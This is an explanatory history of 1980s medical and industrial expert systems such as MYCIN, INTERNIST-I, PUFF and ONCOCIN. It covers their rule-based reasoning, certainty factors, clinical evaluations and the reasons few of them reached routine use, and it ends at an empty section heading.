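# Expert systems in medicine, industry and utilities in the 1980s: effects on responsibility, skill, error and trust

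## What was an expert system, and what could be delegated to it?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. American researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s. During the 1980s hospitals, manufacturers and electricity utilities tried them on judgements that trained people had previously made, such as which bacterium was making a patient ill, whether a generator was about to fail, or what an operator should do in an emergency. Most computers of the time processed numbers or records, but an expert system could apply a specialist's rules of thumb to a case the specialist had never seen.

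Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, a short history of the field, reported that many people regarded MYCIN as the first expert system. A group at Stanford University began MYCIN in the early 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group's own account, explains that this choice is hard because a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long. The doctor has to prescribe on partial evidence, such as the organism's shape under the microscope and the part of the body the sample came from. As evidence that many doctors did this badly, the account cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed antibiotic treatment at a 500-bed community hospital and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The Stanford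 group wanted a program that could stand in for an infectious-disease specialist when none was available.

### Rules, and the program that applies them

An expert system like MYCIN has two main parts. The knowledge base is the store of rules and facts about the subject. The inference engine is the program that applies them, and it contains no medicine at all. MYCIN began with about 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. One of them concerns patients with burns, and LIMSWiki reproduces its English wording from a simplified version of MYCIN written for teaching. In paraphrase:

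> If the culture came from the blood, and the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, then there is evidence of strength 0.4 that the organism is Pseudomonas.

("Gram-negative" describes how the organism reacts to a standard laboratory stain. Pseudomonas is a bacterium that readily infects burns.)

MYCIN's engine mostly applied such rules by backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for evidence that would support it. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe traced this process in the program he had written for his doctoral dissertation. The process starts from one top rule: if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and pick the best. The engine then searches for rules that could establish whether any organism requires treatment. One rule makes treatment depend on whether the organism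 is causing significant disease. Another makes this probable if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so the program prompts the doctor for this information.

The engine uses the burn rule when it tries to identify the organism. It checks the rule's conditions in order. If the culture came from the throat, the rule fails at its first condition, and the doctor never sees a question about burns unless another rule requires the answer. Laboratory findings are an exception to the usual order, because the program asks the doctor for them first and uses rules only if the doctor does not know. Shortliffe's group found that physicians disliked being asked basic questions in the middle of a consultation, so it made the program ask them at the start.

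Forward chaining uses the same rules but starts from the data and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow. Once the blood culture, the stain, the shape and the burns are on record, the engine adds Pseudomonas to the list of suspected organisms, even if no one has asked about it. That conclusion may then satisfy the conditions of further rules. Backward chaining suits a consultation, where every question takes up a doctor's time, while forward chaining suits data that arrive without being requested, such as sensor readings.

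Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of getting rules out of specialists. Shortliffe acted as the knowledge engineer for MYCIN. After each meeting with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, he put the rules they had stated into a working prototype and showed them the results. Some of what specialists did would not fit the rule format. One of MYCIN's experts tended to ask about the skin lesions typical of Pseudomonas only if he already suspected Pseudomonas, and finding them made him more certain. Independent rules could not express that prior suspicion, so Shortliffe had to write a special procedure that held such rules back until all the ordinary rules about the organism's identity had run. A knowledge base was therefore a specialist's practice reworked to suit the program, and the reworking was one possible source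 of mistakes.

### Certainty factors

The 0.4 in the burn rule is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The scale runs from −1 (the evidence has disproved the conclusion) to +1 (the evidence has proved it). Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against balances out. The specialist who supplied the rule also supplied the number.

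When a rule joins several conditions with "and", the engine uses the certainty of the least certain one. Suppose the doctor is certain about the blood culture, the stain and the burns, but only 0.8 sure that the organism is a rod. The four conditions together then count as 0.8, and the engine multiplies this by the rule's own factor of 0.4 to get 0.32. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Certainty Factors* shows the same two steps in MYCIN's internal notation, where the rule's factor appears as 400 out of 1,000. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, a threshold Shortliffe's group chose by trial, the engine treats it as false and drops the rule.

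Now suppose that all four conditions are certain, so that the burn rule gives its full 0.4, and that a second rule supports Pseudomonas at 0.6. The engine combines them like this:

0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76

The second rule closes 60% of the gap between the first rule's certainty factor and 1, which represents certainty. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same answer, and no amount of supporting evidence can push the total above 1. The engine needs another formula when the evidence points in opposite directions. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives a version that adds the two factors and divides by one minus the smaller absolute value. Support of 0.6 and opposing evidence of −0.4 then give 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33.

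The 0.76 measures the strength of the evidence for Pseudomonas, not a 76% chance that the patient has it. If the probability of Pseudomonas were 0.4, the probability of "not Pseudomonas" would be 0.6, but MYCIN counts evidence of 0.4 for Pseudomonas as −0.4 for "not Pseudomonas".

On Heckerman's reading, a certainty factor measures a change in belief. He showed how to translate it into ordinary probability using the likelihood ratio, λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A positive certainty factor equals 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.4 gives a λ of about 1.67, so the evidence multiplies the odds of Pseudomonas by 1.67. If one such patient in twenty has Pseudomonas to begin with, the burn rule raises the probability from 5% to about 8%, but if half of them have it, the same factor raises the probability from 50% to 62.5%.

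The translation also shows the assumption behind the combining formula. A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a λ of 2.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 4.17, and 1 − 1/4.17 is 0.76, which is MYCIN's answer. So the formula agrees with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, but only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, and often they are not. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, and then it turns out that all three relied on the same source. A sensible listener would become less sure, but the certainty-factor calculation would stay the same. If each report counted for 0.5, the total would be 0.875 whether the reports had one source or three. A medical knowledge base overcounts in the same way when two of its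 rules rest on signs that tend to occur together.

The format of MYCIN's rules also made it harder for experts to supply their numbers. The rules run from symptom to disease, because doctors can observe symptoms. But according to research by Tversky and Kahneman that Heckerman cites, physicians prefer to judge how likely a disease is to produce a symptom.

Shortliffe described a certainty factor as a degree of belief, but *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine the numbers. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, called the scheme idiosyncratic and noted that its developers had to revise it when it fell short in practice. Shortliffe himself, writing with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, came to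 favour replacing it with networks grounded in probability theory, which keep track of which facts depend on which.

MYCIN could still give good advice because, as Szolovits and Pauker point out, leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far more dangerous than treating one that is not there, so the program could recommend treatment for every strongly suspected infection. But its certainty factors made it hard to decide how far to trust a particular conclusion. If a forecaster gives a 76% chance on a hundred occasions, the forecast event should happen on about 76 of them, which anyone can check. A certainty factor of 0.76 could not be checked this way, because it did not measure how often the conclusion would be right. MYCIN's designers saw that the two could be confused, and had doctors enter their own uncertainty as whole numbers from −10 to 10, partly to discourage comparison with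 probabilities.

### From research programs to a commercial movement

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started at Stanford in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of unknown chemical compounds from laboratory readings. DENDRAL's lesson was that extensive specialised knowledge could achieve more than a clever general method. Other groups applied this lesson in the 1970s. CASNET diagnosed glaucoma and proposed treatments, PROSPECTOR assessed the chances of finding mineral deposits, and XCON worked out which components a customer's order for a VAX computer required, reasoning forward from the order and the constraints of the site. Fieschi (2012) dates medicine's move from statistical methods towards rules and symbols to 1975–1985 in *The Development of AI in Medicine and the Research Environment*. Most of this work was still research. By Shadbolt's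 count, four of the six early systems he describes never got beyond the prototype stage, though XCON was still in commercial use in 1989.

Commercial expert systems owed much to MYCIN. Stanford researchers removed its medical rules and kept the engine, which they called EMYCIN and which could be filled with rules about other subjects. Firms began to sell such empty systems, known as shells, and soon had them running on personal computers. Governments also funded the field. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project in 1981, Britain followed with the £350 million Alvey programme and the European Community with ESPRIT, and in 1984 French public bodies equipped five university hospital groups for work on medical AI. Shadbolt admits that people lost their sense of what the technology could realistically achieve. The systems that spread in Britain were modest. Alan Bundy, a leading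 British researcher, described the typical success in 1987 as a program of fewer than 100 rules that ran on a PC and diagnosed faults in one piece of specialised hardware. In 1989, in Shadbolt's judgement, the technology had still not really spread beyond the hundred largest listed companies.

### Four degrees of delegation

People at the time usually classified expert systems by task. Shadbolt lists ten types, taken from Waterman, including diagnosis, prediction, monitoring, repair and control. But task is a poor guide to how much authority a system had. A program that diagnoses an overheating bearing might print a report for an engineer to read later, or it might stop the machine. For responsibility and error, it matters more how much a person still has to do between the program's conclusion and its effect, and the cases fall into four degrees.

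The smallest task that can be delegated to an expert system is *answering when consulted*. A geologist enters data from a site into PROSPECTOR, which estimates how likely it is that a certain mineral is there. The geologist chooses when to consult the system and which facts to enter, and someone still has to decide whether to drill.

A person who delegates *watching and warning* lets the system determine when something needs attention. VM, a system related to MYCIN that Lawrence Fagan developed in 1979, monitored patients on artificial ventilation. Such a system takes in data continuously and alerts people when its rules detect a problem. People still decide how to respond, but they may come to depend on the warnings, and if the system then fails to give one, its silence can mislead them as badly as a wrong answer.

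The Stanford group that developed MYCIN first thought of building a program to monitor antibiotic prescriptions and flag inappropriate ones, similar to Cohen's existing project there, which warned of dangerous drug interactions. This would have meant linking the computers of the hospital's pharmacy, clinical laboratory and bacteriology laboratory. The group also realised that a program would need the knowledge to choose antibiotics itself before it could judge prescriptions. A consultant program, which advised doctors using data they typed in, would need the same knowledge but would not require the computers to be linked. MYCIN's role therefore depended partly on the state of the hospital's computers, as well as on any view of what a machine should do.

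The role was still large, because MYCIN went on to the third degree, *recommending an action*. After identifying the likely organisms, it started from a list of drugs for each. For Pseudomonas, the list gave colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin 0.96 apiece and carbenicillin 0.65. Unlike certainty factors, these numbers are probabilities, taken from the Stanford hospital laboratory's records of how often each drug worked on the organism in a dish. The program replaced them with results from the patient's own samples where it had any, rejected drugs that were unsafe for the patient, and looked for one drug that would treat several organisms. If the doctor had already started a drug that might work, MYCIN kept it. The doctor could question the program about its reasoning and was free to ignore its recommendation, but accepting a finished proposal took less effort than working out another. MYCIN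 made recommendations only when someone consulted it, so it skipped the second degree.

At the fourth degree, *acting directly*, the system carries out its conclusions without a person's approval. Engineers call this closed-loop control. For example, a program might read the temperatures in a cement kiln, conclude that the kiln is overheating and cut the fuel itself. An operator may be able to switch the program off, but only after it has begun to act. Systems of the first three degrees are advisory, meaning that a person decides and acts. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a control room operator with a few seconds to accept or refuse a recommendation may have no time to do anything except accept it.

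## How well did medical expert systems diagnose and prescribe?

In the best-known test of a medical expert system, outside specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis about as highly as those of the best infectious-disease doctor at Stanford. MYCIN's developers had by then extended the program from blood infections to meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with nine human prescribers. The study first appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

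### The meningitis trial

A physician who knew neither MYCIN's methods nor its rules about meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. The team wrote a detailed summary of each patient's condition before treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program. Five Stanford faculty members in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no limit on time or on the books they could consult. Together with MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, this made ten sets of prescriptions.

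Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions, which they saw in random order and in a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer. For each case, each judge first wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings both counted as acceptable. With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

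| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
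| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, or 2.5 percentage points. Even if the ratings had been independent, the 95% margin of error on MYCIN's score would have been about ten percentage points either way. They were not independent, because they concerned the same ten patients. Yu and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but the student's score of 30% helped to produce that result, so it is not evidence that MYCIN was better than the strongest specialists.

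The trial shows that MYCIN could treat these patients without prescribing too many drugs. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Prescribing fewer drugs also lost MYCIN votes from the judges. In all three cases where it did not get a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the judges wanted two drugs.

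### Disagreement among the specialists

One of those three cases was meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial form of the disease. Four judges would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four would have added chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. At most four of the eight judges could therefore have approved of anyone's prescription of penicillin alone. In another case, most judges agreed with MYCIN that the patient needed drugs for tuberculosis, but two did not.

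MYCIN's score of 65% therefore does not mean that 35% of its recommendations were wrong. Three of the Stanford faculty members had the publications to qualify as judges, yet no faculty member scored above 62.5%. The judges did not rate one another's recommendations, so the study does not show how high a score a leading specialist could expect. Yu and colleagues thought there would have been more agreement on more routine cases.

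They also checked whether the drugs worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found, which was a more objective standard. The two standards ranked people differently. Faculty member 5 never missed a treatable organism but had the lowest rating of any specialist, while faculty member 1 missed one and had the highest rating of any human. A doctor could pass the laboratory standard by giving every patient several powerful drugs, but that would expose them to side effects and further infections. The judges' ratings took these risks into account but depended on which judges the team had recruited.

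The trial's judges rated prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis. The results support the claim that MYCIN, given a careful written summary, chose initial drugs for the disease about as acceptably as specialists at a leading university hospital. Popular accounts often say the trial proved MYCIN better than doctors at diagnosis, but the judges did not rate diagnoses.

MYCIN scored higher, at 90.9%, in an earlier evaluation on bloodstream infections. Yu and colleagues called the results encouraging but hard to interpret, because the specialists again disagreed about the best treatment and the study was not blinded, so opinions about computers could have influenced the ratings. The gap between the two percentages does not measure how biased the first judges were, because the studies involved different diseases, patients and procedures. The blinded trial is better evidence because it compared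 MYCIN's score with those of people doing the same task under the same conditions.

### INTERNIST-I and the whole of internal medicine

MYCIN dealt with a small part of medicine. At the University of Pittsburgh the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers tried to cover all of internal medicine with a program called INTERNIST-I. By 1982 its knowledge base described more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results, and had taken 15 person-years to build.

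INTERNIST-I compared the patient with a stored profile of each disease. Every finding in a profile had an "evoking strength" from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a "frequency" from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had an "import" from 1 to 5, for how badly it needed explaining, whatever the disease. The program turned these numbers into points. Suppose a patient has jaundice, has been drinking recently, and has deposits called Mallory bodies in the liver. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, these findings have evoking strengths of 1, 2 and 3, which earn 4, 10 and 20 points. The patient has not lost their appetite, as most people with the disease do, which costs 15 points. One other finding, of medium importance, does not fit the disease at all, which costs another 10:

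4 + 10 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 9

The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. If the leading disease had no competitors, or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, the program declared it the diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained, and started again on the rest.

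Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In these teaching exercises, a doctor called the discussant reasons through a patient's record before a pathologist reveals the answer. The team had used no cases from that year to develop the program. They reviewed 42 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base.

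Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-I got 25 right (58%), the hospital doctors who had treated the patients got 28 (65%), and the discussants got 35 (81%). A diagnosis counted as right if the program or doctor stated it definitely or put it at the top of an unresolved list. INTERNIST-I also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the treating doctors and the discussants each named 13.

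The correct answers were more certain here than in the MYCIN trial, because pathologists had confirmed most of them. But the choice of cases favoured the program. Miller and colleagues argued that a case was not a fair test if its diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base, which they estimated to hold 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. That is reasonable for testing the reasoning method, but a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot know beforehand whether the knowledge base includes the disease. If INTERNIST-I found 58% of the diagnoses in its knowledge base, and the knowledge base included 75% of those that came up, it would find roughly 44% overall.

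INTERNIST-I's most common error, which it made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium helps bring on that condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause for the low potassium. It also had no way to withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. Like MYCIN's certainty factors, its scores counted related findings twice. For example, a raised level of the bile pigment bilirubin in the blood usually comes with bilirubin in the urine, and each added points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

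### The view from 1987

Five years later the same journal published *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), an assessment of the field by a physician and two computer scientists. They wrote that few if any programs were working as consultants to physicians. They thought that rules like MYCIN's and profiles like INTERNIST-I's shared a weakness. Both recorded which findings went with which diseases, but contained little about how a disease produced its effects.

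A profile-matching program therefore had trouble when a disease took an unusual form, changed over time, or altered the signs of a second disease, and when earlier treatment had changed how the disease appeared. Rule-based programs became harder to write as the subject widened, because the author had to foresee how each rule would interact with every other, and new rules often interfered with old ones in unexpected ways. In medicine, they had found practical use only in a few limited jobs, such as interpreting lung-function tests. Most of their successes were outside medicine, in narrow tasks such as diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where a mistake mattered less than it would with a seriously ill patient.

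Schwartz and colleagues put their hopes in programs that reasoned about causes. If a patient's reported blood loss was too small to account for their anaemia, such a program could look for another source of bleeding or suspect a laboratory error. The three had worked on a causal program, so they were not neutral, but they admitted that such programs could be impractically slow even on fast computers. They still thought a range of programs might greatly assist physicians by 2000, but probably not much sooner. In the meantime, they suggested more modest uses, such as using INTERNIST-I's data to supply a checklist of diseases to consider, although the lists were usually too long to narrow the search much.

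### Four commercial programs

By the 1990s doctors could buy programs that produced lists of possible diagnoses. One, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), came out of the INTERNIST-I project. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested it alongside DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 difficult case summaries based on real patients, and the researchers entered each case using the vocabulary each program's developer supplied. Each program returned a ranked list of diagnoses, and the experts drew up their own list.

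The right diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52% to 71% of the 105 cases, depending on the program. This test was easier than INTERNIST-I's because a diagnosis far down the list still counted, but it also included diseases missing from some of the knowledge bases, which made it harder. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, the rate fell to about 35–45% when only the top five or ten suggestions counted.

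On average, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant, or about four to seven on a list of 20. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. No program was best on every measure. An editorial in the same issue, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the programs a grade of C.

Yet each program suggested, on average, about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. So the experts' list, which served as the standard for completeness, was itself incomplete. Output that looked poor as a diagnosis could still be useful as a reminder of possibilities the experts had missed.

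Later studies did not settle whether such programs were as good as doctors. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on general diagnostic programs, old and new. On average, the programs listed the right diagnosis 70% of the time, but individual results ranged from 25% to 98%. Seven studies compared the programs with doctors or students and together showed no significant difference, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either side.

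### From a program's score to a patient's care

How much a diagnostic program helps a doctor depends on how often it is right when the doctor is wrong, and on whether the doctor can recognise those cases. In the 1982 test, INTERNIST-I made seven correct diagnoses that the treating doctors or the discussant had missed. A doctor who could pick out those seven would have benefited from the program, even though it was worse than doctors overall. But it also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, and doctors had no sure way to tell which of its suggestions were correct.

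Miller proposed in 1996 that a system be tested by whether users do better at a specified task with it than without it (cited in Berner, 2003, *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*). By that measure the benefit could be small. In a study by Friedman (1999), doctors and students listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before consulting the diagnostic systems Iliad or QMR and in 45.4% afterwards.

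The trials also left out much of the work of a consultation. The MYCIN team started from complete summaries of patients whom doctors had already examined and diagnosed with meningitis. On a ward, someone has to suspect meningitis, gather the findings and describe them in terms the program accepts. In studies that Riches and colleagues collected, a consultation took 22 minutes with Meditel, 30 with DXplain and up to four hours with QMR. Even good advice can arrive too late, or the doctor may not follow it.

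Yu and colleagues said that MYCIN's effect on patient care, its cost and its acceptance by doctors still needed study in a clinical setting. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so nobody found out whether patients would have done better with it. Such evidence was also scarce for its successors. Only three of the 36 articles in the 2016 review covered programs that people had used in real time.

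## Why were few medical expert systems used on patients?

Nobody used MYCIN routinely. In 1984 Shortliffe and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan published a book about the project, and its concluding chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, gives the builders' reasons. Computers that could run the program were still too expensive. Its medical knowledge had gaps and its interface had faults, so it would not repay its cost on problems as narrow as meningitis and blood infections. People commonly attribute MYCIN's absence from hospitals to fear of lawsuits if its advice harmed a patient, but the builders' explanation does not mention the law.

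Liability comes up elsewhere in the chapter, but as a reason for MYCIN to explain its advice. A doctor who prescribed a drug without understanding why it was appropriate could be legally negligent, so the group thought doctors would want to see the program's reasoning before following the advice.

The group had planned to test MYCIN on the wards, but never did. It wrote in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, that the program was fully operational and that a clinical test would have taken little extra work. The group held back because it expected doctors to find MYCIN unacceptable, for what it called mundane reasons. Hospital lawyers might have objected if the plan had gone further, but that does not explain why the group stopped when it did.

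### What a consultation would have cost the doctor

A doctor who wanted MYCIN's advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN's developers considered connecting the machines, but decided that a research program did not justify the expense. MYCIN also ran on a shared research computer called SUMEX. When other people were using it heavily, long pauses between questions could extend a consultation to 30 minutes or even an hour. The developers admitted that doctors would rather phone a specialist.

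Doctors also could not start with the fact they thought most important. MYCIN worked by backward chaining, which meant it requested each fact when a rule needed it. The group had chosen this method partly because the program then had to understand only answers of a word or two. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, wrote an addition called BAOBAB to let doctors first describe the patient in their own words, but it never worked well enough to include.

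MYCIN's two main faults were its narrow knowledge and its long consultations. Adding rules to broaden its knowledge would have made the consultations even longer, because the number of questions grew with the number of rules.

### How much each reason explains

Hardware was an obstacle in 1978, when active work on MYCIN ended. The program was written in Interlisp, a programming language that ran on research computers but not on the machines found in wards and doctors' offices. Moving it to smaller machines would have meant rewriting it. MYCIN's developers knew how much labour that took, because colleagues had just rewritten part of DENDRAL, and they thought it worth doing only if many people would use the result. They did not expect many users, so the hardware problem remained partly because of the problem of acceptance.

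Upkeep explains less of the original decision. By 1984 MYCIN's knowledge was badly out of date because new antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed how doctors treated several common infections. But this happened after work on MYCIN had stopped. The outdated knowledge would have hindered anyone who tried to revive the program, and it shows that a hospital would have needed specialists to keep revising the rules. Even Stanford had trouble keeping such specialists. Two of the project's main medical experts, Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving just as the program needed knowledge of more infections.

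After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the MYCIN group could find funding only for its computer science. Government agencies that paid for clinical work wanted finished programs that they could send to hospitals. The researchers also admitted that they had lost their enthusiasm for a clinical trial. They had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system.

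The best-supported reason is the balance between a doctor's time and the benefit of the advice, which the group itself called the key consideration for physicians. A long consultation might be worthwhile if it greatly helped the patient. But the group thought most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, even though studies had found many of those choices to be poor. If so, doctors had little reason to spend half an hour on a consultation.

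### Two systems that doctors did use

Two other programs from the same circle of researchers help to test these reasons. PUFF interpreted lung-function tests, in which a patient breathes into an instrument that measures the volume and flow of air. If the patient can force out only a small part of the air in the first second, for example, something is probably obstructing the airway. Its developers built it with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical rules. The editors who introduced *PUFF*, by Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, counted the program as one of only two medical AI systems that had reached routine use by the end of the field's first decade, and pointed out that neither needed a doctor to sit down and ask for advice.

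PUFF took its data from the measuring instruments and drafted reports. At Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, a physician who specialised in lung function reviewed each one. According to the developers, the physician accepted over 85% of the reports without change, signed them and entered them in the patients' records. Most of the others needed only a small correction, which the physician could make on the computer. The 85% figure shows that the program saved the physician work on most reports, but it does not measure accuracy, since a reviewer may sign an acceptable report that they would have written differently.

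ONCOCIN had the harder task of advising on chemotherapy for patients in clinical experiments, each of which followed a written plan called a protocol. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues described protocols of 40 to 60 pages that might involve eight to ten drugs. A major cancer centre could have 30 to 60 protocols in use at once. Doctors in a busy clinic often relied on memory, so some patients received too little treatment or suffered unnecessary side effects. One of ONCOCIN's rules applied when a patient started a new cycle of drugs after doctors had cut the previous cycle short. If the patient's blood counts did not call for a reduced dose, the rule set the dose at 75% of the previous dose.

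Doctors at the Stanford oncology clinic already recorded each visit on a paper form called a flow sheet. ONCOCIN, which entered limited use there in May 1981, put a copy of the form on a screen. Doctors filled it in using a 21-key pad with its numbers arranged like those on a push-button telephone. They could enter the data in any order and leave most of the form blank. The program reasoned forward from each entry as it arrived, so its recommendation was usually ready when the doctor finished. The process took five to seven minutes and replaced work the doctor would have done on paper.

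| | MYCIN | PUFF | ONCOCIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | Which antibiotics to give | What a lung-function test shows | Which drugs, doses and tests the protocol requires |
| **Data entry** | Doctor types answers to 50–60 questions | Instruments supply the measurements | Doctor fills in a familiar form on screen |
| **Doctor's time** | Up to 30–60 minutes | Time to read and correct a report | 5–7 minutes, replacing a paper form |
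| **Review** | Doctor may ignore the advice | Specialist checks every report | Doctor approves or changes the plan, and the system records changes |
| **Signature** | Doctor writes the prescription | Specialist signs the report | Doctor signs a printed note of the visit |
| **Use with patients** | None | Routine at one hospital | Limited, at one clinic |

PUFF was used even though its subject was at least as narrow as MYCIN's, so narrowness alone does not keep a program out of use. Narrowness mattered for MYCIN because a doctor would have had to make a special effort to use a program that could help with only a few patients. PUFF's specialist and ONCOCIN's oncologists used their programs while doing work they had to do anyway.

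The comparison also weakens the liability explanation. Chemotherapy drugs are dangerous, yet a clinic at MYCIN's university let ONCOCIN recommend their doses. A doctor made the final decision with all three systems. ONCOCIN may still have caused less legal worry than MYCIN would have, because most of its advice came from protocols the clinic already followed, whereas MYCIN's came from rules written by a few specialists.

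ONCOCIN's first users complained that the program interrupted them with extra questions, so the developers moved these to a later part of the form. Users also complained that they had to give a reason for even trivial changes of dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size, so the developers changed the program to ignore small differences. The users then asked for a printed note of the visit so that they would not have to dictate one, and adding it immediately made the system more attractive. Part of ONCOCIN's appeal was therefore unrelated to the quality of its medical advice.

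ONCOCIN also had advantages that other hospitals might not have been able to provide. Oncologists from the clinic had helped design it, and a data manager was on hand to train doctors and solve problems. Even so, by 1984 it covered only some of the clinic's protocols and patients, and its developers still called it an exception to the daily routine. Its record shows that doctors would use an expert system that fitted their work, but it is weak evidence that such a system would spread.

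### What WHY and HOW displayed

MYCIN's builders had expected its explanations to win doctors over. They assumed that no doctor would take advice from a program whose reasoning they could not examine, so they let users interrupt a consultation by typing WHY or HOW. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* contains a 1978 example about a 34-year-old man with suspected meningitis.

At question 35, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. In paraphrase:

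> It is already established that (2.1) the infection is meningitis, (2.2) the stained sample showed no organisms, (2.3) the infection is bacterial, (2.4) the patient has not had neurosurgery, and (2.5) the patient is more than 10 days old. If (2.6) the patient also caught the infection in hospital, there is evidence for several organisms, including E. coli (0.75) and Klebsiella (0.5).

The user then typed HOW 2.3 to see how the program had concluded that the infection was bacterial. MYCIN listed seven rules by number, each with a figure for the strength of the evidence. In response to HOW 2.5, it displayed that the user had entered the patient's age as 34 at question 2.

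Four questions later, MYCIN asked whether the patient had burns. This time WHY displayed a rule by which serious burns are evidence of strength 0.5 for Pseudomonas. The user typed WHY again to learn why the program was looking for organisms, and MYCIN displayed its top rule, for choosing drugs. Each WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning towards the final goal, while HOW moved down towards the evidence. The commands were fairly easy to build because a backward-chaining program has to record its current goals and the rules it is using to reach them.

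These displays could help a doctor notice a mistyped fact or a condition that did not suit the patient. They were less help if the rule was wrong, because they did not show why burns should point to Pseudomonas. Some rules had a short justification and a journal reference, which users could ask to see, but the program could only print this text and could not reason with it. It also could not adapt an explanation to the person asking, so a student and a specialist would see the same rule. The group discovered how much was missing when it used MYCIN's rules in a teaching program called GUIDON. The rules could produce sound advice, but they left out so many underlying causes that students could not fit them into a coherent picture.

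### What doctors said they wanted

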